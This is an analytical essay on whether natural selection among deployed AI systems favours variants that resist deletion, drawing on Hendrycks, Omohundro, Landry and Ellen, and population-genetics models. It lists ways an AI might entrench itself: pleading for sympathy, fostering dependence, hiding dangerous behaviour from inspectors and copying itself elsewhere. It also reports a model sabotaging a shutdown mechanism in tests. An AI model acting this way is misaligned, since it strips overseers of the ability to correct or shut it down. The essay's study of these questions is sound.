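# Natural selection among deployed AI systems and resistance to deletion

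## Natural selection, copying and two kinds of survival drive

Natural selection is the process in which heritable traits spread through a population because the individuals that carry them leave more descendants than their rivals. Biologists developed the theory for living things, and some writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to AI systems. Companies and users copy, modify, compare and withdraw these systems, and those that remain often become the starting point for the next ones. These writers worry that after enough rounds of this, variants that resist deletion will outnumber the rest, whatever their designers intended.

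A variant is a version of an AI system that differs from others in its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its instructions, its memory or the code around it. A variant and the later systems that people or programs derive from it form a lineage. An instance is one running copy. Deletion permanently removes the system, whereas ending an instance or withdrawing a product from sale leaves the stored weights intact. Resistance to deletion is any trait that makes deletion less likely, whether or not the system intends that effect.

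### Lewontin's conditions

Charles Darwin presented natural selection as a struggle for existence among organisms. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced that account to what he called its "logical skeleton". Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
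- Inheritance: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

While all three hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will evolve.

His wording of the inheritance condition is awkward because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a simple counterexample. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects fitness. So the trait, rather than fitness, has to pass from parent to offspring. Lewontin's later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents alongside the original, requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.

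Neither version mentions genes. Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open, since a population would evolve whether the resemblance came from chromosomes, other material in the cell or culture. He also left open why some individuals do better. They need not compete for anything scarce, since two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. He concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

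One of his examples is not alive by most definitions. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single RNA molecule in a tube with the raw materials for more RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and the faster copiers took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. If the ingredients lasted, an hour with the inhibitor would multiply the mutant about 40,000 times more than the original.

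AI systems fit the standard conditions for natural selection fairly well. Developers produce many versions, a copied weights file matches its source almost exactly, and some versions get copied far more than others. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks bases his argument on these conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that his conclusion does not follow, but they agree that natural selection does not depend on DNA or carbon-based life. Godfrey-Smith points out that the standard conditions also don't distinguish natural from artificial selection, so domestication, where a breeder decides which animals reproduce, meets them too.

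Lewontin's conditions apply within a population, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that he never defined one. This matters for software because a translation model and a chess engine can both be AI systems without competing for anything. Removal without copying is a borderline case of natural selection. Godfrey-Smith imagines a disease that kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces. The proportions shift, but he is inclined to call this only part of natural selection. Similarly, deleting some AI variants changes the mix of those that remain, but new variants arise only if something keeps copying the survivors with changes. Those changes can't be unlimited, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which recovers Lewontin's conditions as a special case of a more general process, includes a limit on the rate of variation.

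### Fitness and the arithmetic of selection

*One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of an open LibreTexts textbook, defines the absolute fitness of a type as the expected number of offspring of an individual of that type. For an AI variant, fitness is the number of copies or descendants it leaves relative to its rivals. A mediocre model installed on every new phone is therefore fitter than a brilliant one on a single server. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also equates fitness with reproductive success, and adds that at first people will decide which systems get computing resources and hence which lineages grow.

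How fast individuals reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they have. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. It is therefore safer to compare growth over a fixed period when people update systems on different schedules.

The arithmetic is short. Let there be P individuals of one variant and Q of another, and let each leave W₁ and W₂ copies per generation respectively. A generation later there are W₁P and W₂Q. The odds of the first variant against the second, which were P/Q, are now P/Q multiplied by W₁/W₂. The same multiplication happens every generation, so after t generations:

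odds after t generations = starting odds × (W₁/W₂)^t

Only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters. If both variants are in decline, the one that declines more slowly still takes over.

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 1.05 copies for every copy a rival leaves, a 5% advantage. Its rivals initially outnumber it 99 to 1.

| Generation | Odds (variant : rest) | Share of population |
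|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.116 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 150 | 15.2 | 94% |
| 200 | 175 | over 99% |

An observer might not notice much for the first fifty generations. Over the next hundred, the variant grows from a tenth of the population to nearly all of it. Its initial rarity matters much less than the size of its advantage. A variant that starts at one in a million, ten thousand times rarer, needs about 283 generations to reach half the population instead of 94. With a 1% advantage, going from 1% to half takes about 460 generations.

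Selection ran much faster in a real case that LibreTexts describes, in which a macaque carried a modified monkey relative of HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, researchers gave it an antiviral drug. The amount of virus in its blood fell, then recovered as a resistant mutant spread. The mutant was undetectable in week 13, at about 65% by week 16 and universal by week 20. An exercise in LibreTexts assumes one resistant copy at the start of treatment, an effective population of 150,000 viruses and a generation of about a day. With those figures, the odds formula implies that the mutant left roughly 1.56 copies for each copy the original left.

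The formula leaves out luck. A new variant starts as a single copy, which can vanish by accident however good it is. ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, a set of lecture notes on population genetics, gives the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's approximation that a new variant with a small advantage s survives with a probability of about 2s, if the population is steady in size and family sizes vary at random. For a 5% advantage, that is about one chance in ten. The worked example starts at 1% of the population, and in a large population a variant that common is unlikely to be lost by chance. The example also assumes that the advantage never changes, which is a strong assumption for products whose owners can change their minds. The RNA mutant lost its whole advantage as soon as the inhibitor was gone.

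### The Price equation

The odds formula tracks variants that copy faithfully. AI developers rarely leave it at that. They choose a model as the basis for the next one and then retrain it, so that both the choice and the retraining shape what comes out. Biologists separate two such influences with an equation by George Price, who presented it as "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general" in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). In the notation that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses, slightly simplified, it reads:

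Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A parent's relative fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. E is the average over all parents.

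In words, the average of a trait changes by the amount that bearers of the trait out-reproduce others, plus the average change between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. Gardner calls the first part, Cov(w, z), the selection term and the second, E(w Δz), the transmission term.

Price illustrated this with students, an example in which selection requires no reproduction. If passing a course depends on IQ and the course does not change IQ, the difference in average IQ between students who enrol and those who pass is due entirely to selection. If IQs also change during the course, the full equation is needed.

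A hypothetical case with AI systems illustrates both terms. Two variants have equal market shares. In tests, variant A stalls 10% of the time when ordered to shut down and variant B stalls 30% of the time, for an average of 20%. Customers copy B 1.5 times as often as A, perhaps because it is better at finishing long jobs. The relative fitnesses are then 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and the selection term is 2 percentage points. With faithful copying, the next generation would stall 22% of the time. But if the developer retrains every copy before release, and retraining lowers each variant's rate by 5 points, the transmission term is −5 points and the average falls to 17%.

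If the retraining had removed only 2 points, the average would have stayed at 20% while selection for stalling continued just as strongly. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. Richer individuals have more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents but tend to be poorer than them, so the population never changes. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that selection is absent.

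Retraining belongs in the transmission term, which covers everything other than selection, including any process that makes descendants differ from their ancestors (Frank 2012, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*). New instructions, added memory, and skills that a system learns in use and passes on belong there too. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this last kind of inheritance, called Lamarckian after the pre-Darwinian naturalist who thought that organisms pass on what they acquire in life.

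This bookkeeping depends on treating whole AI systems as the individuals. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the equation to machine learning and finds that standard training methods share a mathematical form with natural selection. A training run looks like selection when its internal steps are analysed, but in an analysis of which systems persist in the market, training is a change to a lineage between one generation and the next.

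The Price equation is true by definition, and critics have called it empty for that reason. Gardner replies that it defines selection and was never meant to forecast anything, since a forecast needs a model with further assumptions. That seems right, so the equation alone cannot show that a population of AI systems will come to resist deletion. That conclusion also requires evidence that systems that resist deletion leave more copies, and that retraining does not undo the difference. The equation does show that there is no selection for resisting deletion if every deployed copy resists to the same degree, because the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against it.

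### Terminal and instrumental self-preservation

"Survival drive" can mean two things. A system with a terminal, or intrinsic, survival drive values its continuation as an end in itself. A system that shows instrumental self-preservation protects its continuation only because doing so serves another goal.

An AI agent's survival drive can be instrumental or terminal. Suppose an agent has orders to move a company's records to new servers by Friday, and it resists when an engineer tries to shut it down on Wednesday. Its drive is instrumental if it resists only because it can't move the records once it has stopped. It would then have no reason to resist if the engineer convinced it that another system would finish the job just as well. An agent with a terminal drive would try to survive even after it had moved all the records and had a better successor waiting. It would copy its weights to a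 hidden server to escape erasure, and it would have ruined the migration if that had been necessary to survive. The two agents might behave identically on Wednesday, and an observer could tell them apart only by arranging a situation in which survival conflicts with the task.

Boudry and Friederich distinguish between different arguments for expecting AI systems to protect themselves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so advanced systems will tend towards it unless someone builds them not to. His argument does not depend on evolution. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, appealed instead to natural selection, which he said would favour "systems that prioritize their own survival above all else" if people program advanced AI incorrectly. Taken literally, Sutskever's phrase describes a terminal drive, which selection alone is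 not enough to produce.

Selection requires no motive of either kind. The macaque's virus became resistant although the researchers were trying to suppress it and the virus had no preferences. Biologists speak of organisms as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, but *The purpose of adaptation* states that selection only makes this appear to be their purpose.

The same can happen with software. Suppose one variant of an office assistant stores its notes in a format that no other program reads. After a year, payroll depends on those notes, and whenever a manager proposes replacing the assistant, somebody works out the cost and the firm drops the proposal. Meanwhile, new branches copy the head office's setup, including the format. The engineer chose the format in a hurry, the managers would rather be rid of the assistant, and the assistant has no preference about being replaced.

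## The argument that systems which resist deletion will outnumber the rest

People worried about machines they could no longer get rid of long before there were computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He described machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent, in which watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" does among machines what natural selection does among plants and animals. Useful machines would multiply, and more and more people would spend their lives tending them. Butler called on people to destroy every machine at once. If they found that impossible, it would prove that they had already "raised a race of beings whom it is beyond our power to destroy". Butler's machines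 survive because people need them, without doing anything to protect themselves.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) applied a similar idea to computers in *Artificial Life*. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that reproduce and evolve, because it would be profitable. They suspected that in any medium that can hold a lot of information, patterns emerge that spread by taking over its resources, and they saw computer viruses as an early case. They also expected computers to gain more control as people came to depend on them. In their darkest example, people might agree to dismantle self-reproducing war machines already in place and find that they could not.

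### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, turned these themes into an explicit argument. His conclusion is broader than deletion: he expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whatever they intend. The part that concerns deletion runs roughly as follows:

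1. AI systems vary.
2. Later systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some systems get copied more than others.
4. Resisting deletion raises the number of copies a system leaves.
5. Competition weakens people's ability to steer which systems spread.
6. So systems that resist deletion come to outnumber the rest.

The first three are Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI meets them. He expects many AI agents rather than one, since armies, companies and private users want different things, and groups of models tend to make better predictions than single ones. He contrasts this with a scenario he finds highly improbable, in which a trustworthy laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and supplies it to nearly everyone. The laboratory's intentions would then shape most AI agents, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

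Developers can produce a similar system by copying an old one, modifying it, or training a new one from scratch with the same architecture and data. One AI can also imitate another's behaviour. Hendrycks counts all of these as resemblance, because the Price equation requires only similarity between one iteration and the next. Whether such loose resemblance is enough to make a lineage is a separate question. To show that some systems are copied more than others, he points to ordinary products. Suppliers keep improving what sells, and competitors imitate it, as they did with TikTok's short clips.

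In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks says that because AI meets these conditions, the hazard is "a question of degree". The conditions alone do not establish this. His own list of things that meet them includes car designs, languages and musical genres, and nobody expects cars to evolve resistance to being scrapped. He replies that a car design is not an agent and that political parties, another item on the list, cannot exist without humans, whereas AI agents may one day act in the world without human help. That may well be true, but it is a further claim about AI. Variation, resemblance and unequal copying guarantee only that some traits will spread, so the case for resistance to deletion depends on the fourth and fifth premises.

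The conclusion that selection favors selfish AI systems also does not show that they will resist deletion. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. A warehouse robot could be selfish in this sense and still have a button that stops it.

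### Two AIs, and some ways to stay in place

Hendrycks compares two hypothetical AIs. One is simple to deactivate, while the other has become part of an organisation's daily operations and would be inconvenient or difficult to deactivate. He argues that people are much more likely to deactivate the first, which leaves the second "to be propagated into the future".

In the example of two AIs, one easy to delete and the other difficult, a company that rents the easy one and switches it off ends only its own instances. The developer can keep selling the model to others, so the switch-off lowers the variant's fitness only by reducing the number of copies in use and perhaps by deterring other customers. The example also shows why the difficult AI survives, but not why anyone would make more of it.

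The paper mentions many ways in which an AI could become hard to remove:

- It could argue that an accessible off-switch makes it less reliable.
- It could make its operators depend on it for their success, wellbeing or basic needs.
- It could take on essential functions in power grids, financial systems or users' personal lives.
- It could appeal to sympathy, for example by pleading not to be turned off or by imitating a dead relative, until people object to its deactivation or governments grant it a right not to be "killed".
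- It could hide dangerous behaviour during inspection, so that inspectors shut down only the systems that hide it badly.
- It could copy itself to other computers.

An AI system needs some understanding of its operator to argue against being switched off, but it can become indispensable without any. One of Hendrycks's examples is Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that provides companionship to single men. Its makers only need to make it good company. He expects users who come to rely on it to oppose deactivating it, even if it becomes dangerous. The resistance would then come from people, much as in Butler's letter.

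### What is true by definition

Hendrycks says that "by definition" an AI that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate. Part of this is a truism that applies to any kind of object, not just AI. If two kinds of system are alike except that owners remove one of them less often, there will be more of that one.

Taken strictly, the claim that systems which resist deletion will outnumber the rest is false, because something can propagate without surviving for long. Pacific salmon, for example, die after they spawn. An AI agent that shuts itself down as soon as it finishes a job may be cheaper to run than one that lingers, and customers may start many more copies of it. Hendrycks makes a similar point in an appendix, where he writes that selfishness "does not always imply individual self-preservation", because an agent can sometimes spread its information better by giving resources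 to its offspring or sacrificing itself for its relatives.

There is also a problem with what counts as resistance. If it means any trait that makes removal less likely, then being accurate, cheap or pleasant to use is a form of resistance, since nobody wants to remove a program that works well. The conclusion that resisters will dominate would then mean little more than that good products will. The worrying version is about systems that stay although the people responsible for them want them gone. Whether those will dominate is an empirical question, and a small extension of the arithmetic of fitness shows what it depends on. For copies in use, a variant's fitness over a year is:

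W = 1 − (d × e) + n

Here d is the chance that an owner wants to remove a given copy during the year, e is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and n is the number of new copies per existing copy. Resistance in the worrying sense lowers e. With some invented figures:

| Variant | d | e | n | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to remove | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Entrenched, otherwise the same | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.34 |
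| Entrenched, and buyers are wary of it | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Easy to remove, but better at the job | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.35 |

Hendrycks's two AIs correspond to the top two rows. Over ten years, the odds of the entrenched variant against the easy one rise about sevenfold. But if customers warn each other about the entrenched variant and new buyers adopt it only a quarter as often, those odds fall by more than 40%. A variant that people seldom want to remove does about as well as one they seldom manage to remove.

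Entrenchment matters most when a market has stopped growing. If no one makes new copies of either variant, the easily discarded one shrinks to 70% of its numbers each year and the entrenched one to 94%, so after ten years the ratio of entrenched to easily discarded copies has grown about nineteenfold. This is a small problem for Hendrycks's scenario, in which AI systems multiply and change very quickly. In such a population, traits that lead people to make new copies matter more than traits that stop them from discarding old ones.

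Evidence for the premise would have to show that systems last because they resist removal, and that they would not have lasted anyway by being useful, cheap or well liked. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect this but no measurements.

### Internet Explorer

Hendrycks describes one program that makes a good test of the argument, although he uses it only to illustrate evolution outside biology. Microsoft, which had a near-monopoly on personal computer software, released its web browser Internet Explorer in 1995. Hendrycks notes that the company prevented users from removing the browser and required it for access to certain websites. It is hard to think of ordinary software better protected against deletion. In the early 2000s, more than nine in ten people on the web were using it.

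Internet Explorer lost most of its users even though it was hard to remove from Windows. As the web changed, pages broke in it, and it got a reputation for being slow and insecure. People downloaded other browsers, above all Google's Chrome. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 and now promotes Edge, which it builds on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's technology therefore spread to a rival's product, although users could remove Chrome whenever they liked.

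In the formula, e was close to zero while d kept climbing. Users who could not delete Internet Explorer left it on the disk and stopped opening it. Counting files would have made it look successful for years after it had stopped mattering. An AI system has its effects mostly by running, so the number of copies in use is usually a better measure than the number stored.

Internet Explorer's history partly supports Hendrycks's argument. It was the most widely used browser for years, and its protected position probably helped, though it is hard to separate the effect of users being unable to remove it from the effect of its coming with every new Windows computer. Its engine also survives in a mode of Edge, because many companies built internal sites that work properly in nothing else. Like the difficult AI in Hendrycks's example, the engine has lasted because removing it would disrupt daily work,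 though only as a compatibility feature in another browser.

Unlike a browser, an AI agent could notice that its users were leaving and try to talk them out of it. It could also respond by getting better at its job, which would be an advantage under the formula too.

### Competition and human steering

Even if resistance did help a system survive, people could choose against it. A company that found its software hard to remove could refuse to buy from that supplier again, and a government could require a working off-switch. The premise about competition is meant to answer this objection. Hendrycks argues that some developers will build AIs that put human interests first, but others will build less scrupulous ones and win. An agent instructed "don't break the law" has fewer options than one instructed "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will tend to do better when the opportunity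 arises. After release it may be too late to correct the choice, just as it is now too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection. When a firm picks the most competitive AI because its rivals would otherwise overtake it, the firm formally makes the choice, but he thinks the choice is better understood as natural selection.

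His evidence comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up abilities that their makers had not planned. At each step, he says, people had less oversight, and researchers who used to talk about "designing" AIs now talk about "steering" them.

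This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It is much weaker evidence about deletion, since AlphaZero was no harder to switch off than Deep Blue. The premise supports the conclusion only if competition rewards systems for being hard to remove. Sometimes it does, because a supplier profits when its customers can't leave. But suppliers also compete for customers who want to be able to leave, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that even a fiercely competitive market would favour selfish traits as long as people plan what they build.

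### The difference from instrumental convergence

Hendrycks's argument is easy to confuse with an older one by Omohundro. Omohundro's is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to adopt some of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to keep people from turning it off. He says some very smart people still dispute this logic.

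Omohundro's argument requires an agent that has a goal, knows that people can turn it off and can work out what would happen if they did. It doesn't require rivals, copies or descendants, so it would apply even to a single system. Hendrycks's argument requires a population in which some variants spread faster than others, but the variants don't need to reason, so it also covers the office assistant that stayed in use only because payroll depended on its notes.

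The two arguments also imply different remedies. If a developer trained an agent that didn't care whether it was shut down, Omohundro's argument would not apply to that agent, but selection could still favour other developers' agents that did care, if those spread faster. A law that forced everyone to replace every AI system after two years, however entrenched, would remove most of the advantage of resistance, though a capable agent might still see a reason to evade the law.

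Hendrycks uses both Omohundro's argument and the evolutionary one. In his fictional account of how things might go wrong, many agents start to preserve themselves because, as Omohundro argued, they can't achieve their goals if they stop functioning. Selection adds to this effect only if some agents preserve themselves more than others. Hendrycks considers the evolutionary argument more robust because he thinks earlier accounts often depend on flaws in training or random failures. But he says an agent that pursued power to the extreme could make itself less fit when it has many competitors, so selection might produce only moderate self-protection, less than Omohundro's argument predicts.

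### Cowen's complaint

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had not built a model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models and asked why nobody had applied them here, given that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. He also found the paper's examples of bad incentives weak. One was a story about a dog that pushed children into the Seine to earn steak for rescuing them, and another, about cobra breeding in colonial India, was probably false.

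Cowen wanted any model to account for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, as they were already doing when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He thought AIs would therefore evolve to please people, at least for a while. He doubted that this would lead to ruthless AIs, since most people don't want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted the model to allow for contracts. Economists study how a principal can pay an agent in a way that gives the agent reason to do what the principal wants. Cowen suggested that if AIs don't mind risk, the right contract might get ideal work out of them. If they do mind it, they will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

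The point about pleasing people is strong, and the number of new copies in the formula represents it. Hendrycks listed both being useful and appearing useful among the traits likely to spread, but people can only copy what seems to please them. The point about contracts does less to answer the worry about deletion, because the threat to stop investing in a system has no force if its owners can't manage without it.

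In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model profit-maximizing firms that use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of AI itself. In their model, machines that distort production in favour of making more machines can displace machines that produce efficiently. Unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, these self-promoting machines destabilize every efficient arrangement of the economy, and consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable competitive outcome.

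This result weakens the hope that people's preferences will be enough, since the firms in the model try to choose what serves them. But perfect transparency is a very high standard, and the result is about machines that cause more machines to be made, which is a different advantage from being hard to remove. Formal models from 2026 deal more directly with the period in which people decide which systems grow.

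### Landry and Ellen's stronger claim

Hendrycks regards the outcome as likely unless people act against it, and recommends safety research and international cooperation. The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen go further. They argue that an AI able to sustain itself must eventually converge on propagating itself, whatever goals people give it. They call this substrate needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material that a system runs on.

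Landry and Ellen's argument is about what *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes as fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, meaning AI together with the mines, factories and power stations that keep it going without people. The hardware wears out, so the system has to keep making replacements. The parts differ slightly in their physical structure and in the code they hold. Some variants will happen to be better at getting themselves maintained and reproduced, and those variants will spread. Landry and Ellen think it absurd to suppose that none of an enormous number of variants would ever have such an advantage.

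Landry and Ellen argue that a controller added to detect and correct harmful changes could track only a small fraction of the effects that all the parts have on the world. It would remove the harmful variants it detected, but the rest would remain and multiply. Machines also need different conditions from living things. Chip production, for example, involves melting silicon at about 1,400°C, and hardware tolerates temperatures that would kill people. Landry and Ellen argue that the spreading variants would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and that the only safe course is never to build such a system.

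*The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* contrasts substrate needs convergence, which comes from selection acting on a system's components from outside, with instrumental convergence, which comes from the system's internal pursuit of its goals. The argument does not need Hendrycks's assumption that there will be many competing agents, because Landry and Ellen treat even a single worldwide AI as a population of parts.

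The most pressing objection is that the effect might be too slow to matter. Critics who accept that there would be some selection pressure toward resisting deletion suggest that it might be very weak, and that a superintelligent system might correct errors so well that no change would be measurable before the Sun destroys the Earth. One of them remarked that the second law of thermodynamics also guarantees human extinction eventually, but nobody plans around it.

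Ellen replies that evolution among machines would be far faster than the roughly 3.4 billion years life needed to produce a species capable of destroying itself. Code can pass between machines in milliseconds, without waiting for a new generation, and a system that learns produces new variants deliberately instead of relying on random mutation. He expects human extinction within hundreds of years at most. In support, he says that the energy used by technology has grown roughly exponentially for a thousand years, and that if that growth continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years.

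The energy figure doesn't resolve the objection. It extrapolates a trend that began long before AI and would apply equally to a civilisation without it, and it doesn't show how fast selection changes machine components. Fast copying doesn't resolve it either, because a system that can spread a new variant in milliseconds can also compare its code with a stored original in milliseconds. Ellen has a better answer, which is that such a comparison catches a corrupted file but can't identify a change that the system made on purpose while learning and that does harm only in untested circumstances. Hidden faults of that kind are difficult to find even in today's neural networks. Still, the argument depends on harmful variants arising faster than the system can find and remove them, and Ellen says he can't calculate the actual rates. Without them, "eventually" could mean a few centuries or longer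 than the Earth will last.

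## What is copied and what is deleted when the organism is software

In most animals, the body that dies is the same one that would have reproduced, so biologists can usually agree on how to count individuals and deaths. An AI system has several parts that people copy and delete separately. Hendrycks mostly discusses whole agents, while Landry and Ellen discuss components. A claim about which variants will resist deletion can be true of components but false of agents.

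### Five things that can persist

Instances, stored weights and lineages can all persist, and so can agents and styles of behaviour. An agent, as companies now sell them, combines weights with standing instructions, a memory that grows with use, and code that lets it operate other programs. A style of behaviour, such as a habit of flattering the user, can pass from one model to another through training data even if the two share no weights.

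| What persists | What copying means | What deletion means |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Starting another process, with or without the conversation so far | Ending the process and discarding its working state |
| Stored weights | Duplicating a file | Erasing every copy of the file, including backups and downloads |
| Agent | Duplicating its weights, instructions, memory and code, or only some of them | Erasing the parts that made it distinctive, even if the weights remain |
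| Lineage | Deriving a new system from an old one | Erasing all the members, so that nobody can derive more |
| Style of behaviour | Training another model on examples of it | Removing it from every model that has it and from the data that would teach it again |

Anyone with access to the machine can end an instance. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can erase them, but once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, nobody can erase every copy. A model's descendants depend on it to different degrees. According to OpenAI's list of shutdown dates, fine-tuned versions of a model, which customers have trained further on their own examples, go offline on the same schedule as the original model. A fine-tuned version of an openly published model is usually a complete file that keeps working after the original disappears, but an adapter stores only a small set of changes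 and still needs the original's weights.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that someone copying an agent can copy only its weights, add its instructions, or include the entire conversation so far. If two copies each keep a different part of the original's memory, it is unclear which of them, if either, is the original. An agent can also disappear gradually. Over a few years a firm might update its assistant's weights, rewrite its instructions and delete its old records until nothing remains of the system it first installed, but its staff would still say they had used one assistant throughout.

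A forum post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to the code that trains and runs a model, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained model. On this view, erasing a set of weights kills one adult, and the developer can train another from the same code. The post concludes that engineers have taken over the role of evolution. The comparison fits a laboratory that can afford to repeat a training run better than it fits customers, who could not rebuild the model they use if its weights disappeared.

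### Hard cases

If an instance ends after every task while its model runs millions of times a day, ending it removes very little, much as the death of a skin cell makes little difference to a body. An instance matters more if it has written notes that later instances read, or if the developer trains the next model on a record of its work, because something it did has been passed on. Erasing those notes would do more damage than ending the instance.

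When a developer stores a model's weights without running them, the model survives but leaves no descendants until somebody loads it. It resembles a stored seed, which can stay viable for a long time. In 2005, researchers in Israel germinated a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old. Stored weights remain usable only as long as somebody keeps the file and the means to run it. If a developer archives every model it releases, no selection happens within the archive, since every variant in it survives equally well.

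It is harder to classify a successor trained on its predecessor's outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model receives no weights from the old one and may have a different architecture, yet it picks up the old model's phrasing and habits. Lewontin's condition for inheritance requires only that offspring resemble their parents, so distillation qualifies. The lineage would therefore continue even if the developer erased every copy of the old weights. However, the new model can learn only the behavior that the outputs show. If the old model would have resisted a shutdown order but never received one while the training examples were collected, the new model may never learn to resist.

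### Lineages whose instances end readily

Selection on a lineage can favour instances that stop promptly, and the advantage can be large. Suppose two variants do the same one-hour task equally well on rented machines, but instances of the first stop when they finish, while instances of the second occupy their machines for another fifteen minutes. In a thousand machine-hours, the first variant completes 1,000 tasks and the second completes 800. If customers respond by shifting their use so that the first variant gains 25% relative to the second every month, it would go from 1% of the market to half of it in about 21 months.

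Instances of one variant also share a reputation. If one of them stops an engineer from shutting it down, its owner may withdraw all of them. Under a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a trait that harms its bearer and helps its relatives can spread if r × b is greater than c, where r is how closely related they are, b is how much the relatives gain and c is how much the bearer loses. For copies that run on identical weights, r is 1, the highest possible value. A willingness to be shut down can therefore spread whenever the other copies gain more than the instance loses, and an instance that has finished its work loses almost nothing.

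A model variant can be hard to delete even if its instances stop promptly. Prompt stopping makes the model cheap to run, so thousands of firms may build it into their products, and withdrawing it would then disrupt all of them. Selection can also favour instances that run longer. A company that judges its companion chatbot by minutes of conversation will keep the versions that are best at prolonging chats.

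### Which part is the agent

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want the law to be able to reward and punish AI agents, which requires telling one agent from another. They propose treating as a single agent any collection of AI entities that behaves as if it were pursuing one coherent set of aims, whether that is an instance, a swarm of instances or everything that runs on one model.

What counts as a shutdown depends on whether the instances of a model share the same goals. If they do, ending one conversation leaves others to pursue those goals, and the agent has little reason to resist. If each conversation forms its own goals from the user's request, ending it ends an agent. The AI company Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models had acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues argue that this promise can persuade an agent to accept shutdown only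 if what Anthropic preserves shares that agent's goals. They add that some goals refer to the agent itself. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an AI that wants to help a user itself might not be satisfied that a copy will do so.

Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies, based on Palisade Research's tests of whether models would interfere with a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself", though other models showed no such difference. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. This is thin evidence that models care about their copies, because a model trained on many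 stories about death might respond to the phrase "never run again" without having any view about which copies count as itself.

Selection acts on whatever is copied at unequal rates, regardless of what the agent identifies with. An agent might care only about its own conversation while people choose among sets of weights. Resistance to deleting the conversation would then spread only if it also led people to run those weights more often.

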